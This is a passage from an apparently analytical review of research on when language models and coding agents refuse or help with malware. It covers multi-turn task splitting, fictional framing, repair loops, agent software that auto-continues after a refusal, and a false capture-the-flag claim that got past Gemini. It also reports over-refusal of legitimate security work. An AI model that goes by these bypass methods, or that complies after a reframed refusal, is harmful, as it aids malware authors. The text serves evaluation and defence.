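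The last stage is also an imperfect measure of danger. A program can finish without an error and do nothing harmful. A working program meant to keep running in the background might fail the test because it never finishes. Checking for the intended effect, as *PentestEval* does with its generated exploits, gives better evidence but requires a safe target for each program.

Accepting a harmful request matters even if the resulting code rarely works. In the single-file workspace, about two-thirds of tasks ended with harmful code that didn't run. A user with broken code has a reason to ask for a repair, and a skilled user may be able to fix it without help.

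### The same model with and without an agent

Saha and colleagues also gave the explicit text requests to the seven models directly, without an agent. Six models produced harmful code more often as agents, and the average rose from 31.4% to 44.8%. For o1 and Llama 3.1 70B, the increase could have been due to chance. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 34.1% to 15.0%, partly because it asked clarifying questions and nobody was there to answer them in the automated test.

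The two conditions may not be fully matched. With one response to each of the 80 explicit requests, every rate should be a multiple of 1.25%. Three of the seven rates without an agent are not, which suggests that some responses are missing from the calculation.

Part of the increase may come from how the agent software responds to a refusal. In some recorded runs, the model first refused, but the software automatically told it to continue. The model then planned the task again, described it as educational, and gradually produced the full program. In an ordinary chat, the first refusal would have stood unless the user asked again. A developer could change how the software responds without retraining the model.

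Results with other agent software also suggest that the software affects how often requests are accepted. When both ran GPT-4.1, OpenHands accepted 15.0% of the explicit requests, while SWE-Agent, another open-source coding agent, accepted 33.75%. The result for OpenAI's Codex agent is less useful for comparison because that agent ran on a different model. A coding agent's refusal rate should therefore be reported with the agent software and its version as well as the model.

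Saha and colleagues tested a simple defence on the multi-file projects, an instruction telling the agent to check the request and the workspace for possible harm before starting. Acceptance fell by 19 to 43 points for four of the five models but hardly changed for Qwen3-235B. The four models could apparently recognise many of the malicious projects when told to check, so missing knowledge can't fully explain why they accepted them before. The test used only malicious projects, so the instruction's effect on refusals of harmless requests is unknown.

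### Risky operations in words and in code

The results of *RedCode* (2024) seem to conflict with those of RMCBench, in which models refused less often when the request contained code. In the part of *RedCode* that tests whether coding agents will carry out risky operations, agents refused more often when the request supplied the code than when it described the operation in ordinary language.

RMCBench tests whether a model will write or finish a malicious program, while this part of *RedCode* tests whether an agent will perform an operation. An explicit text request in RMCBench names the harm, but a request for an operation can sound routine. For example, a request to clear out a folder sounds harmless, while a script may show that it would delete files the user needs. In both tests, models may refuse more often when the danger is easier to see, whether in words or in code.

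The programming language also seems to matter. *RedCode* found that agents rejected risky Python code more often than risky code in Bash, a language for operating-system commands. In RMCBench, models refused 15.82% of requests involving Python code, 4.33% of those in Go and none in Bash, though the Bash figure may be based on few programs. Chen and colleagues suggest that models recognise harm more easily in Python because they saw more Python in training.

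Researchers could test this explanation by presenting each operation in words and in code, with and without a sentence stating its harmful effect. If the results conflict because the danger is easier to see in some requests than in others, adding the sentence should raise refusal rates for both words and code and narrow the gap between them.

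## Conversations with repeated requests and error messages

A repair loop gives a model many occasions to refuse, because the user or the coding agent comes back with a new error after each fix, perhaps dozens of times. If a model that refuses the plain request helps during the loop, there are four possible reasons: the user made more attempts; the conversation had grown to include the model's own earlier help; the harmful purpose was spread over several messages, none of which shows it alone; or the error messages made the work look like ordinary debugging. Most experiments change at least two of these factors at once.

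### More attempts

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and every attempt is independent. The chance of at least one compliance in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ,

which for 30 attempts is 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45. A model with a 98% refusal rate would therefore comply at least once in nearly half of all series of 30 attempts, without any story, error message or memory of what came before. Even a model that complied with only 0.1% of requests would do so at least once in about 3% of these series.

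Independence is a strong assumption, though. The 2% compliance rate could also mean that the model always complies with 2% of requests and never with the rest, in which case making a request 30 times would work no more often than making it once. Or the model might comply 20% of the time with 10% of requests and never with the others. Thirty attempts would then succeed for about 10% of requests.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* provides some evidence on this. Six models each answered 7,664 prompts from ten general test sets, and every refused prompt outside the most harmful group then got four fresh attempts. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the refused prompts drew a mixture of refusals and other answers. Those shares would be the same if each model had a fixed chance of complying with any prompt, between 0.5% and 4% per attempt, so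 they don't show whether some prompts were more likely to succeed than others. But the study also estimates that about 11% of a group of 265 mixed prompts would get help on all of four further attempts, which would be almost impossible if every prompt had a 4% chance. The models probably had a few borderline prompts and many that they refused nearly every time. If the same is true of requests for malicious code, 30 attempts will succeed less often than the simple formula predicts.

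A repair loop can also work against the user, because a program with several faults needs several fixes and the model may refuse any of them. Suppose a program has five faults and the model refuses 30% of repair requests. If the user asks once for each fix, the chance of getting all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the user can ask twice for each, the chance rises to about 62%. Researchers who report a refusal rate for repair loops therefore need to state how many retries they allowed and whether success means one fix or a finished program.

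Comparisons between conversations and single prompts can be distorted by the number of attempts. If a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and earlier rounds don't affect later ones, a ten-round conversation will contain at least one compliance 18% of the time. A researcher who compared that directly with the 2% rate for single prompts would find that the refusal rate fell by 16 points, and might blame the conversation for it. A fair comparison would use ten separate requests, each made in a new conversation.

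### Earlier messages in view

Saebo and colleagues tested the effect of earlier context on 50 CyberDualEval tasks. For each task, they asked GPT-5.6 Terra to analyze a flaw, demonstrate it and write an exploit, either in three fresh conversations or in one continuous conversation. The number of requests was the same, so only the earlier context differed. The model refused none of the analysis requests in either setup.

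| | Demonstrations refused (of 50) | Exploits refused (of 50) | Refusals by the model | Blocks by the provider's filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversations | 13 | 31 | 1 | 43 |
| One conversation | 9 | 32 | 6 | 35 |

Total refusals hardly changed, at 44 and 41. The refusal rate for risky requests was 3.9 percentage points lower in the continuous conversation, but the margin of error is about 16 points if the two conditions are treated as separate groups. With that margin and only one run of each condition, Saebo and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

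The model itself refused six requests in the continuous conversations and one in the fresh ones. The earlier steps in the continuous conversations may have made it clearer where the work was heading. But with only seven such refusals, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in eight. The filter also stopped fewer requests in the continuous conversations, so the model had more chances to refuse.

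Context had a clearer effect on the agent's performance. The average number of steps it took on an exploit fell from 15.2 to 5.3 when it could build on its earlier results, and its success rate on the risky requests that Saebo and colleagues could check rose by 6 percentage points. For a user who repeatedly asks for repairs, the main benefit of a long conversation may be that the model already has the program in its context.

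Help, refusals and unrelated talk in a conversation may have different effects. The main experiment in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* shows how much this can matter. It gave nine models the final request alone, after a harmless question, or after a larger version of the request that they were expected to refuse.

Answering the harmless question first made every model less likely to comply, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. Refusing the larger request first made some models more likely to comply and others less likely. Claude Opus 5 complied with 29.3% of the requests when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger one, and three other Anthropic models also became more likely to comply. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 58.8% to 43.3%.

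Those final requests asked for a negative opinion about some kind of institution, which is very different from asking for malicious code. A second experiment used requests from public test sets that a model sometimes refused. Most of them asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. None of the six models tested became significantly more willing to comply after refusing a larger request, and Opus 5 became 13.3 points less willing. Each model answered each request only once per condition, so the figures for individual models are rough. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a user who is refused a whole program will do better by asking for a smaller part of it.

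In a successful repair loop, the model's earlier replies contain help instead of refusals. The same study cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues in which GPT-5 mini did not refuse 32.7% of objectionable requests, a share that rose to 65.8% after a scripted earlier act of compliance. It also cites tests in several languages where attacks succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations but in 6.6% of those that began with a refusal. The initial refusals may not have caused this second difference, because a model is more likely to refuse at the start when the request is obviously harmful. Experiments on repair loops should therefore report results separately for conversations in which the model has already helped and those in which it has already refused.

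### A purpose spread over several messages

A user could build the thermostat program by asking for code that reads a temperature, then code that compares two numbers, then code that switches a heater. No single message would mention a thermostat. If the finished program were harmful, a model that judged each message separately would have little reason to refuse any of them.

*MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 kinds of malicious software. A language model wrote 1,821 plain requests, 5,430 single-message jailbreak versions, and 3,601 conversations that divide a malicious task into up to five smaller ones. Each message in a conversation has a label for how suspicious the exchange is by that point, on a four-step scale from benign to malicious.

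Models refused harmful requests much less often in the conversations than in the single messages. Refusal rates fell most for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B (54.1 percentage points), GPT-4o (45.0) and a Claude Haiku model (37.5). All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about current products.

Dividing the task is only one possible cause of the fall. Zhou and colleagues also added jailbreak strategies to the smaller tasks, and the conversations and single messages in their random test sample might not ask for the same programs. Sending each smaller task in a new conversation would show whether having them in the same conversation matters.

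A lower refusal rate is also partly appropriate here, because the early messages may be harmless. Zhou and colleagues write that a model should step in only once the conversation crosses a line. A better measure would record whether the model stops when the purpose becomes clear and how much of the program it has supplied by then, since a refusal at the fifth message does little good if the first four answers already contain most of the malware.

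Zhou and colleagues then trained nine open-weight models on their prompts. Averaged over two test sets, the refusal rate rose from about 22% to 48%. On logic bombs, programs that do damage when a set condition is met, it rose from about 17% to 40%, even though the training data contained none. A written safety instruction, used instead of training, raised the overall average by less than 4 percentage points. Saha and colleagues got a much larger gain from an instruction to check a project for harm, perhaps because most of the models Zhou and colleagues used were small.

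The training reduced scores on two sets of ordinary programming exercises only slightly, by 0.9 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.9 to a gain of 3.3. But such exercises rarely look suspicious, so they don't test whether the trained models also refuse legitimate security work or long debugging sessions. Zhou and colleagues argue that the models learned to tell harmless prompts from malicious ones, but they rely on selected examples, which are weaker evidence than a false refusal rate.

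Training also raised refusal on four public test sets that contain only single requests, with an increase of 28.1 points on RMCBench. Some of the improvement on conversations may therefore come from a general increase in caution, and the results don't show that the models learned to track a user's purpose across messages. Researchers could test this by training one model on single requests and another on conversations, then comparing them on both.

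Splitting a harmful request across several messages can get it past an agent even when the agent has no access to earlier messages. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) contains 199 sequences of three engineering tickets, which are short work orders for programmers. Each ticket looks ordinary, but together the three changes create a security flaw in a web application. In the paper's opening example, the last ticket is a bug report, and the standard fix makes the flaw exploitable. After the third ticket, an automated attack tests whether the flaw is real.

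Nine coding agents produced an exploitable application in 53.3% to 85.9% of the sequences, counting only applications that still ran, and refused twice. Four of the agents also received each whole change as a single direct request. The two Claude agents refused most of these requests, and the two OpenAI agents mostly wrote a safer version of the code. The same four agents then worked through the tickets in one continuous session.

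| Agent | Exploitable, separate sessions | Fall in one continuous session | Exploitable, one direct request | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 85.9% | 22.6 points | 20.4% | 35% |
| GPT 5.4 | 61.8% | 2.0 points | 9.3% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 15.4 points | 0% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.3% | 10.4 points | 1.9% | 20% |

The last column shows the fall as a share of the difference between separate sessions and a direct request. Steinberg and Gal write that the continuous session closes only about half of this gap, but by their own figures it closes between 4% and 35%. The evidence for their conclusion that forgetting is not the main cause is therefore stronger than they claim. Most of the flaws remained when the agent could see all the earlier tickets.

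The wording of the direct requests may exaggerate the gap. Steinberg and Gal describe these requests as ordinary tickets that explain what to build without naming a type of flaw. Yet several of the refusals they quote cite a request to introduce a vulnerability. If the direct requests stated the insecure result more openly than the three tickets did, some of the gap comes from that wording rather than from the division into steps.

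The agents could often recognise the finished flaw when asked to look for problems. When Opus 4.6 reviewed the combined changes, it approved 18.1% of the exploitable ones, and 8.5% when it could read the whole application. Steinberg and Gal selected their sequences partly by whether they got past reviewers like these, so the approval rates for other sequences would probably be lower. A developer could have a second model review the accumulated code after every few requests, since the latest request may contain nothing worth refusing.

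If the four agents in the table had failed independently, at least one would have produced the flaw in about 99% of sequences. The actual figure was 95%, because the agents tended to resist the same sequences. An attacker who switched models would therefore gain somewhat less than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

*MOSAIC-Bench* measures exploitable code, and an agent can write a safe version without refusing the request. The attacker also hides the purpose completely, while a user who pastes in a half-finished password stealer reveals much of it, which gives a model a better chance of noticing harm. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026), a study of coding agents, also suggests that a longer exchange can produce material that models refuse in chat.

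### The error message

An error message shows that someone has tried to run the program, and the file names or addresses in it may reveal a target. If the code is malicious, both are reasons for more suspicion, even though the message may make the request look like ordinary debugging.

The nearest direct evidence comes from *Same Request, Different Boundary*, by Yang, Hong and colleagues, which used a long scripted conversation about security that closed with a report of failure. That report had only a small and inconsistent effect on compliance. It described the failure in general terms, and an actual error message in a request to repair malware could have a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

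To measure how error messages affect refusal, researchers could give a model the same faulty program with four different messages. The first would only ask the model to find the fault. The second would add a sentence saying that the program fails, and the third would include the real error text. The fourth would replace that text with harmless output of the same length from the same program. If refusal fell as much with the harmless output as with the error text, the cause would be the extra text. If the sentence about failure had the full effect by itself, the technical details would not matter.

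In a coding agent, the error usually arrives as tool output rather than as a user message. The user may have given only one instruction, many steps earlier, and not asked again for anything harmful. Tests should therefore place the same error text in both positions. A provider's filter might also check only one of them.

Researchers must also choose between live and scripted loops. In a live loop, the model's own code produces the errors, as in real use. But a skilled model may finish in two rounds while a weaker one takes twenty, which gives the weaker model more chances to refuse. A scripted loop gives every model the same errors and the same number of rounds, but it includes answers the model might never have written. If the model would have refused an earlier request in the script, its later responses show how it behaves at that point in the conversation, but not how often a user could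 reach that point. Running both kinds of loop would show whether the choice affects the results.

### Fiction and a repair loop together

A user can combine fictional framing with repeated repair requests, for example by asking for a program that a character writes and then returning with the errors it produces. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen test sets and found that only one, MOCHA, had conversations of several messages, and that none combined such conversations with jailbreak framing.

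They appear to have overlooked part of MOCHA. Zhou and colleagues say they added jailbreak strategies to the smaller tasks in their conversations, so at least one test set includes the combination. But they chose the strategies at random from a varied list, and they divided a new program across each conversation instead of asking the model to repair an existing one. Their results therefore can't show what happens when a story and a repair loop occur together.

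The missing experiment needs four conditions, with plain and fictional versions of both single requests and repair loops. Suppose it produced these invented refusal rates:

| | Single requests | Repair loop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95% | 90% |
| Fictional | 85% | 60% |

Fiction alone lowers refusal by 10 points, and the repair loop alone lowers it by 5. If the two effects simply added up, the refusal rate for a fictional repair loop would be 95 − 10 − 5 = 80%. The measured rate is 60%, so the other 20 points belong to the combination. Statisticians call this an interaction:

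60 − 85 − 90 + 95 = −20.

The size of the interaction depends on how one expects separate effects to combine. Fiction triples the compliance rate from 5% to 15%, and the repair loop doubles it from 5% to 10%. If these effects multiplied, using both would produce 30% compliance and 70% refusal, leaving only 10 points to attribute to the interaction. Either method is acceptable, but researchers should choose one before they see the results. A measured refusal rate of 70% would count as an interaction if the effects were expected to add, but not if they were expected to multiply.

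To give the model the same number of attempts in both conditions, researchers could prepare a series of ten repair requests for each program, each containing the code at that stage and the error it produces. The repair loop would present all ten in one conversation, while the single-request condition would start a new conversation for each. The fictional versions would repeat the same short story in every message, because otherwise it would appear once in the repair loop and ten times across the separate conversations. The two conditions would then differ only in whether the model could see the earlier rounds.

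The refusal rate must then cover the whole series. Researchers could count a series as refused only if the model refuses all ten requests. Under that rule, and if attempts were independent, the 95% in the first condition would correspond to a refusal rate of about 99.5% for each request. Researchers could instead count a series as compliance only if the program works at the end. The first rule would count any help as compliance, while the second is closer to measuring the damage a user could do. Researchers could report both results from the same conversations.

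Detecting an interaction takes many programs because the errors in all four rates add up. With the invented rates above, researchers would need about 100 different programs in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point interaction, and roughly 1,600 in each to detect a 5-point one. They would need fewer if they used the same programs in all four conditions, or if they started from requests that models sometimes refuse and sometimes meet.

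The same four conditions should include legitimate programs, since a novelist or a student can also need several rounds of repairs.

The answer would affect how developers test their models. If fiction and repair loops have separate effects, a developer can test each alone and add the effects. If they interact as in the example, a developer who tested them separately would find refusal rates of 85% and 90% and would not know that combining them lowers the rate to 60%.

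## Records of real use and single demonstrations

In an experiment, researchers choose the stories, claims and error messages a model receives. Records of real use show what people send without a researcher's direction, but they rarely show why a model refused or helped.

### How ordinary a repair request is

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. ChatGPT wrote code in 82,843 of the 837,989 conversations. About three-quarters of those used a version of GPT-3.5, and the rest used GPT-4.

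To find out what users wanted, the researchers removed the code from the English conversations and had a language model sort each message into a category, such as writing new code, explaining code or fixing a bug. Fixing bugs and writing code were the most common purposes, both in opening requests and later in the conversation. Of the 19,859 follow-up requests in the paper's table, 11,304 (57%) were for bug fixes. The share among all follow-ups is probably lower, because the table includes only the two most common follow-ups to each kind of opening request. The researchers don't report an accuracy figure for the sorting.

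In the same table, 63% of the follow-ups to bug-fixing requests asked for a fix, compared with 49% of the follow-ups to requests for new code. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report no statistically significant link between the type of opening request and the type of follow-up. That result is hard to reconcile with a 14-point gap between two groups of 8,017 requests each, though the identical group sizes may be a copying error.

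ChatGPT caused some of these loops by writing programs that could not run because they relied on software packages that do not exist. The researchers read the English conversations in which this happened and found that no user suspected the package was invented. Most users kept asking about the errors, and ChatGPT never identified the cause. A long run of error messages is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, since an honest user can be stuck for many rounds on a mistake the model made.

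A filter that wrongly stopped 1% of the 11,304 bug-fixing requests would interrupt about 113 ordinary users. By comparison, Khanmohammadi and colleagues found only 34 conversations with a refusal that mentioned malware.

### Refusals in WildChat

Khanmohammadi and colleagues found refusals by searching for typical phrases, so their counts are approximate. They sorted the results by wording and then looked for conversations where the user wrote again and received code.

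| Wording of the refusal | Conversations | Code came later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" or similar | 1,085 | 26 | 2.4% |
| Apology | 533 | 25 | 4.7% |
| Mentions illegality | 152 | 40 | 26.3% |
| Gives a security reason | 41 | 0 | 0% |
| Mentions malware | 34 | 7 | 20.6% |
| Mentions a policy violation | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| All | 1,859 | 112 | 6.0% |

The overall figure of 6% combines two ways of checking. Two researchers read every conversation in the four smaller groups and found later code in 61 of 241, or 25%. For the two largest groups, GPT-4o-mini first picked out 128 likely cases, and the researchers read only those. They confirmed 51, which is 3% of the 1,618 conversations in these groups. The researchers didn't read the other 1,490. If GPT-4o-mini missed later code in 5% of them, the total would rise from 112 to about 187, or 10% of all refusals.

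The groups also contain different kinds of request, and many of the "I cannot" replies had nothing to do with harm. One of the paper's examples is a request for a complete banking system, which a model might decline because the job is too large. If the user then asks for one part of the system and gets it, that is a good outcome.

The paper does not make clear which model refused. Khanmohammadi and colleagues introduce these conversations as cases where a prompt had led to code in WildChat but a model refused it in their later experiment. In that experiment, they sent 1,126 of the original prompts, each in four wordings, to five newer models from OpenAI, Cohere and Alibaba. But they describe sending only the user's first message, so no user could have replied to a refusal. The follow-up messages almost certainly come from the original conversations, so ChatGPT probably made the refusals,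 in 2023 or 2024.

On the other reading, a newer model refused and the later code came from the old ChatGPT conversation. The 112 cases would then combine one model's refusal with another model's code, so they would provide no evidence about persistence.

Even on the more plausible reading, the sample is incomplete because the researchers appear to have searched only conversations in which ChatGPT produced code at some point. That leaves out users who were refused and gave up, so the 6% is not the share of all refusals that a second message could overturn.

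The later code isn't necessarily harmful either. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call these cases "refusal circumvention", but they count any code that follows an explicit refusal. After ChatGPT refuses to write a keystroke recorder, a user might ask for a program that detects such recorders, or explain that the first request was a misunderstanding. Any code ChatGPT then wrote would count. Identifying compliance would require comparing the later code with the request ChatGPT first refused. Others could do this because the researchers have published identifiers for the 112 conversations.

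That check matters most for the seven malware cases. They make up about 21% of the 34 conversations, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%. Any results would be about models that are now two or three years old.

### Debugging malicious tools

Developers can see far more conversations than WildChat contains, and they publish selected cases of misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts that appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups. ChatGPT refused direct requests for exploits and keystroke recorders. But the users mostly asked for components, and ChatGPT wrote and debugged code for tasks such as reading the passwords stored in a browser. OpenAI thinks the users probably assembled the components into malicious tools elsewhere, but could not verify this. It disabled the accounts.

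It isn't obvious that ChatGPT should have refused all of these requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), many requests from a group of Korean-language accounts fell into a "gray zone" of dual-use activity. ChatGPT helped the group write, change and debug scripts that extracted saved passwords and browser cookies. These scripts can be used legitimately, for example to recover one's own passwords. OpenAI also had evidence from the wider pattern of activity that the model may not have had in any one conversation.

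One group deliberately hid that pattern from the model. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who opened an account with a temporary email address, used it for a single conversation about one small improvement, then abandoned it and opened another. The developer asked ChatGPT for help with problems including a failing network request and errors in the code that notified the attacker of each new victim. The second problem sounds much more incriminating, but its purpose may have been less obvious to the model, depending on how the request was worded. The report does not include that wording and mentions no refusals.

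This repair loop was spread across separate conversations, with one repair in each. A model trained to recognize a harmful purpose building up over many messages would have seen no such buildup in any one conversation. OpenAI found the accounts through its large-scale detection of cyber abuse, which, unlike the model, can connect activity across accounts.

Coding agents have since taken over much of the loop. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 and describes three examples:

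- A French-speaking political activist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit in one session, and it worked against at least four websites.
- A Chinese-speaking group set up agents that wrote exploits, tried them on its own copies of security products and revised them until they worked.
- A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security software detected its malware, and rebuild any that it did.

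In the last two examples, a failed test prompted the next repair without anyone having to ask for it. A refusal at any step could have interrupted the work, but Anthropic's account of its cyber cases does not mention whether Claude refused any of the coding requests. The account shows that Claude helped with long repair loops on malicious tools, but the number of similar loops that ended in a refusal is unknown.

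### A claimed role after a refusal

Only one case in these reports clearly involves an attacker claiming that a request was for security work. Google describes an attacker who asked its model Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise attacking systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. The attacker kept using the claim for several weeks while working on phishing, exploits and code for controlling hacked web servers.

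This case is more informative than most because the model refused the request when it was made without the claim. That allows a comparison, though of only one response with the claim and one without. The second message was also a second attempt, and Google doesn't give its full wording, so a different phrase or chance could have changed the answer. The attacker kept using the claim, which suggests that it worked more than once, but Google doesn't report how often it failed.

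After finding the activity, Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other resources and used the case to strengthen its classifiers and the model. The same claim might therefore work less often today. If the model simply learned to treat the claim as suspicious, it would wrongly refuse honest competitors more often.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes a similar change of wording in a non-coding task. A user running a Russian propaganda operation asked Claude to help score staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the user relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring system.

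### Why detected cases give no refusal rate

A threat report includes only misuse that a developer found and chose to describe. Anthropic writes that its 2026 cases are the most notable and novel activity it has identified and "aren’t typical misuse", so they would not include an attacker who simply gave up after a refusal.

The largest published set of cases has a similar bias. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware and 80% used Claude Code. Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. Accounts that Claude helped for weeks probably had more detail than accounts it refused at once. The paper does not report how many harmful requests the accounts made or how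 many Claude refused.

Uneven detection can greatly distort estimates of how often a model helps with harmful requests. Suppose 1,000 people try to get help with malware, and a model refuses 900 of them and helps 100. If the developer detects 10% of those refused and 50% of those helped, it will find 90 people who were refused and 50 who were helped. Of the people detected, 36% received help, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

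The bias can also go the other way. Blatant requests are easier both to refuse and to detect, while a request for one harmless-looking component may escape notice. If the developer in the example detected half of the people the model refused and a tenth of those it helped, the model would have helped in only 10 of the developer's 460 cases (about 2%). Nobody can calculate the refusal rate from the cases without knowing both detection rates.

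Developers detect misuse in ways that vary too much for a simple correction. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's own detection tools, its enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), on phishing and scripting, describes an account registered with an email address that was also reportedly used to send phishing messages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on investigations of break-ins by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, so some of its evidence comes from victims' systems rather than from conversations with Gemini.

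Attackers can also hide behind other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report used only stolen access keys for a month, mixing the activist's traffic with that of the keys' owners. Other attackers use several developers' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that a single operation may use different models at different points. A refusal in OpenAI's records may therefore have delayed an attacker only until they switched to another company's model.

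Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year they studied and 56% in the second, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic (2025) describes its safeguards as "generally effective", but a collection of cases in which people misused Claude cannot show whether that is true.

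A developer could get better evidence from its existing records by having people label the requests and answers in a random sample of the conversations its classifiers flagged in a given month. It could then publish the share of requests that the model refused, with separate figures for repair requests and claimed purposes. This would still miss harmful requests that the classifiers didn't flag. A random sample of unflagged coding conversations could help estimate how many there were, though harmful requests may be so rare that the sample would need to be very large.

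Despite these limits, the threat reports show how real attackers behave, which experiments can't. Attackers have asked for repairs, split their work into ordinary-looking parts and, in at least one case, invented a role after a refusal. Researchers can use this information to choose realistic test conditions.

### A single successful demonstration

SecurityWeek's *New Jailbreak Technique Uses Fictional World to Manipulate AI* reports that in March 2025 a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, who had no experience writing malware, used an invented world to get language models to write a working password stealer.

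A single success shows that a model can fail to refuse. The demonstration would have refuted any claim by a developer that its model would never write such a program. It also went further than most tests of refusal, because the researcher got a working program. Saha and colleagues found that coding agents often accepted harmful tasks without producing code that ran.

SecurityWeek does not report how the models responded to the plain request, so its account does not show that the story caused the failure. The models might have complied without it. In MalwareBench, DeepSeek-R1, from one of the companies whose products Cato tested, refused only 54.4% of plain requests.

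The number of attempts is also missing. If the researcher succeeded on the only attempt, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 2.5% to 100%. With one success in 1,000 attempts, it would run from about 0.003% to 0.6%. A reader who knows only that the method worked once can't tell which range applies. Cato got results from several products, which makes an extremely low success rate less likely, but a company looking for a weakness would normally adjust its approach until something worked and then publish that version.

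The researcher also gave the models continuous feedback during the work, so the story and the repeated help were both present. The story might have led the models to cooperate and the feedback might have made the code work, or the feedback might have contributed to both. Separating their effects would require the four-condition experiment on fiction and repair loops.

The result comes from one employee of a security company and one kind of program, which is too little evidence to support SecurityWeek's claim that it proves AI can turn novice attackers into experienced ones. A better test would recruit people without security training and randomly assign some of them to work without a model, because instructions for many simple malicious programs are already public.

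## Tests by developers and public institutes

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. The card often contains the earliest refusal results for the model. Developers can also test a model with its filters switched off, which outside researchers usually can't do. But developers want to sell the models they test, and they choose the prompts, write the labelling rules and decide which results to publish.

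### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests with jailbreak prompts and a third with security requests drawn partly from real use. The jailbreak tests cover only the model, not the classifiers that OpenAI runs alongside it in production.

One jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics, written by language models acting as attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

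If these are the system card's prompts, the way OpenAI made them explains part of the improvement. OpenAI had told the attackers to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to score badly, as the card acknowledges. Suppose an old and a new model each comply with 10% of a large pool of prompts, and the prompts that work on the old model are no more likely than the rest to work on the new one. A test using only the prompts that worked on the old model would show refusal rates of 0% for the old model and 90% for the new one, even though they are equally robust. The actual selection was weaker than this, since GPT-5.6 Sol still refused more than half of the prompts.

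Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training. This makes it less likely that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacker's style, but Astra still has an advantage over older models.

In the other jailbreak test, the attacker reads the model's answers and adjusts its approach over several turns. OpenAI reports the result for an attacker allowed *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing *n*. The test also measures harm rather than refusal, so a model that tried to write malware but produced something useless could still pass.

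This is the part of the card's jailbreak tests most like a repair loop, but the attacker is looking for a weakness, whereas a user in a repair loop may just be returning with the next error.

The third test takes requests from eight sources: three of real chat conversations, two of artificial agent tasks, and three of agent tasks modelled on real security-related use. Each response gets a safety score from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed), and OpenAI averages the scores so that a source with many requests doesn't outweigh a smaller one. An average of 0.95 could come from 5 clearly disallowed responses in 100 or from 10 that each scored 0.5, so it can't be converted into a refusal rate.

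The card's descriptions of these tests do not list fiction or repair requests as separate categories, so the tests cannot show whether Astra refuses less often when a request takes either form. The real conversations probably include many repairs, since fixing bugs is one of the most common reasons people use coding models. OpenAI also lists repeated attempts, and harmful work split into individually permissible steps, among the threats it prepares for.

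According to the card, Astra handles harmful requests more safely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to refuse harmless ones. In biology, however, false refusals of benign requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, while safe responses to the most dangerous requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%. Because an overall improvement can hide a rise in false refusals in one field, the general result is weak evidence about false refusals in security work.

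### Anthropic's tests of Claude as a coding agent

Anthropic tests whether its models refuse malicious requests in its coding agent, Claude Code, as well as in chat. *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle*, a news report on Claude Opus 4.5, describes an agentic coding test in which the model refused all 150 malicious requests. If the requests were independent, the upper 95% confidence bound on its compliance rate would be about 2%. But the model did worse in a separate Claude Code test that included requests to create malware.

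Opus 4.5's results on general requests were also close to perfect. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card: Alignment and Safety*, a commentary, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 99.78% of prohibited requests and refused 0.23% of benign ones, with cybersecurity among the most common topics of those refusals. A score of 99.78% leaves little room to measure improvement in the next model.

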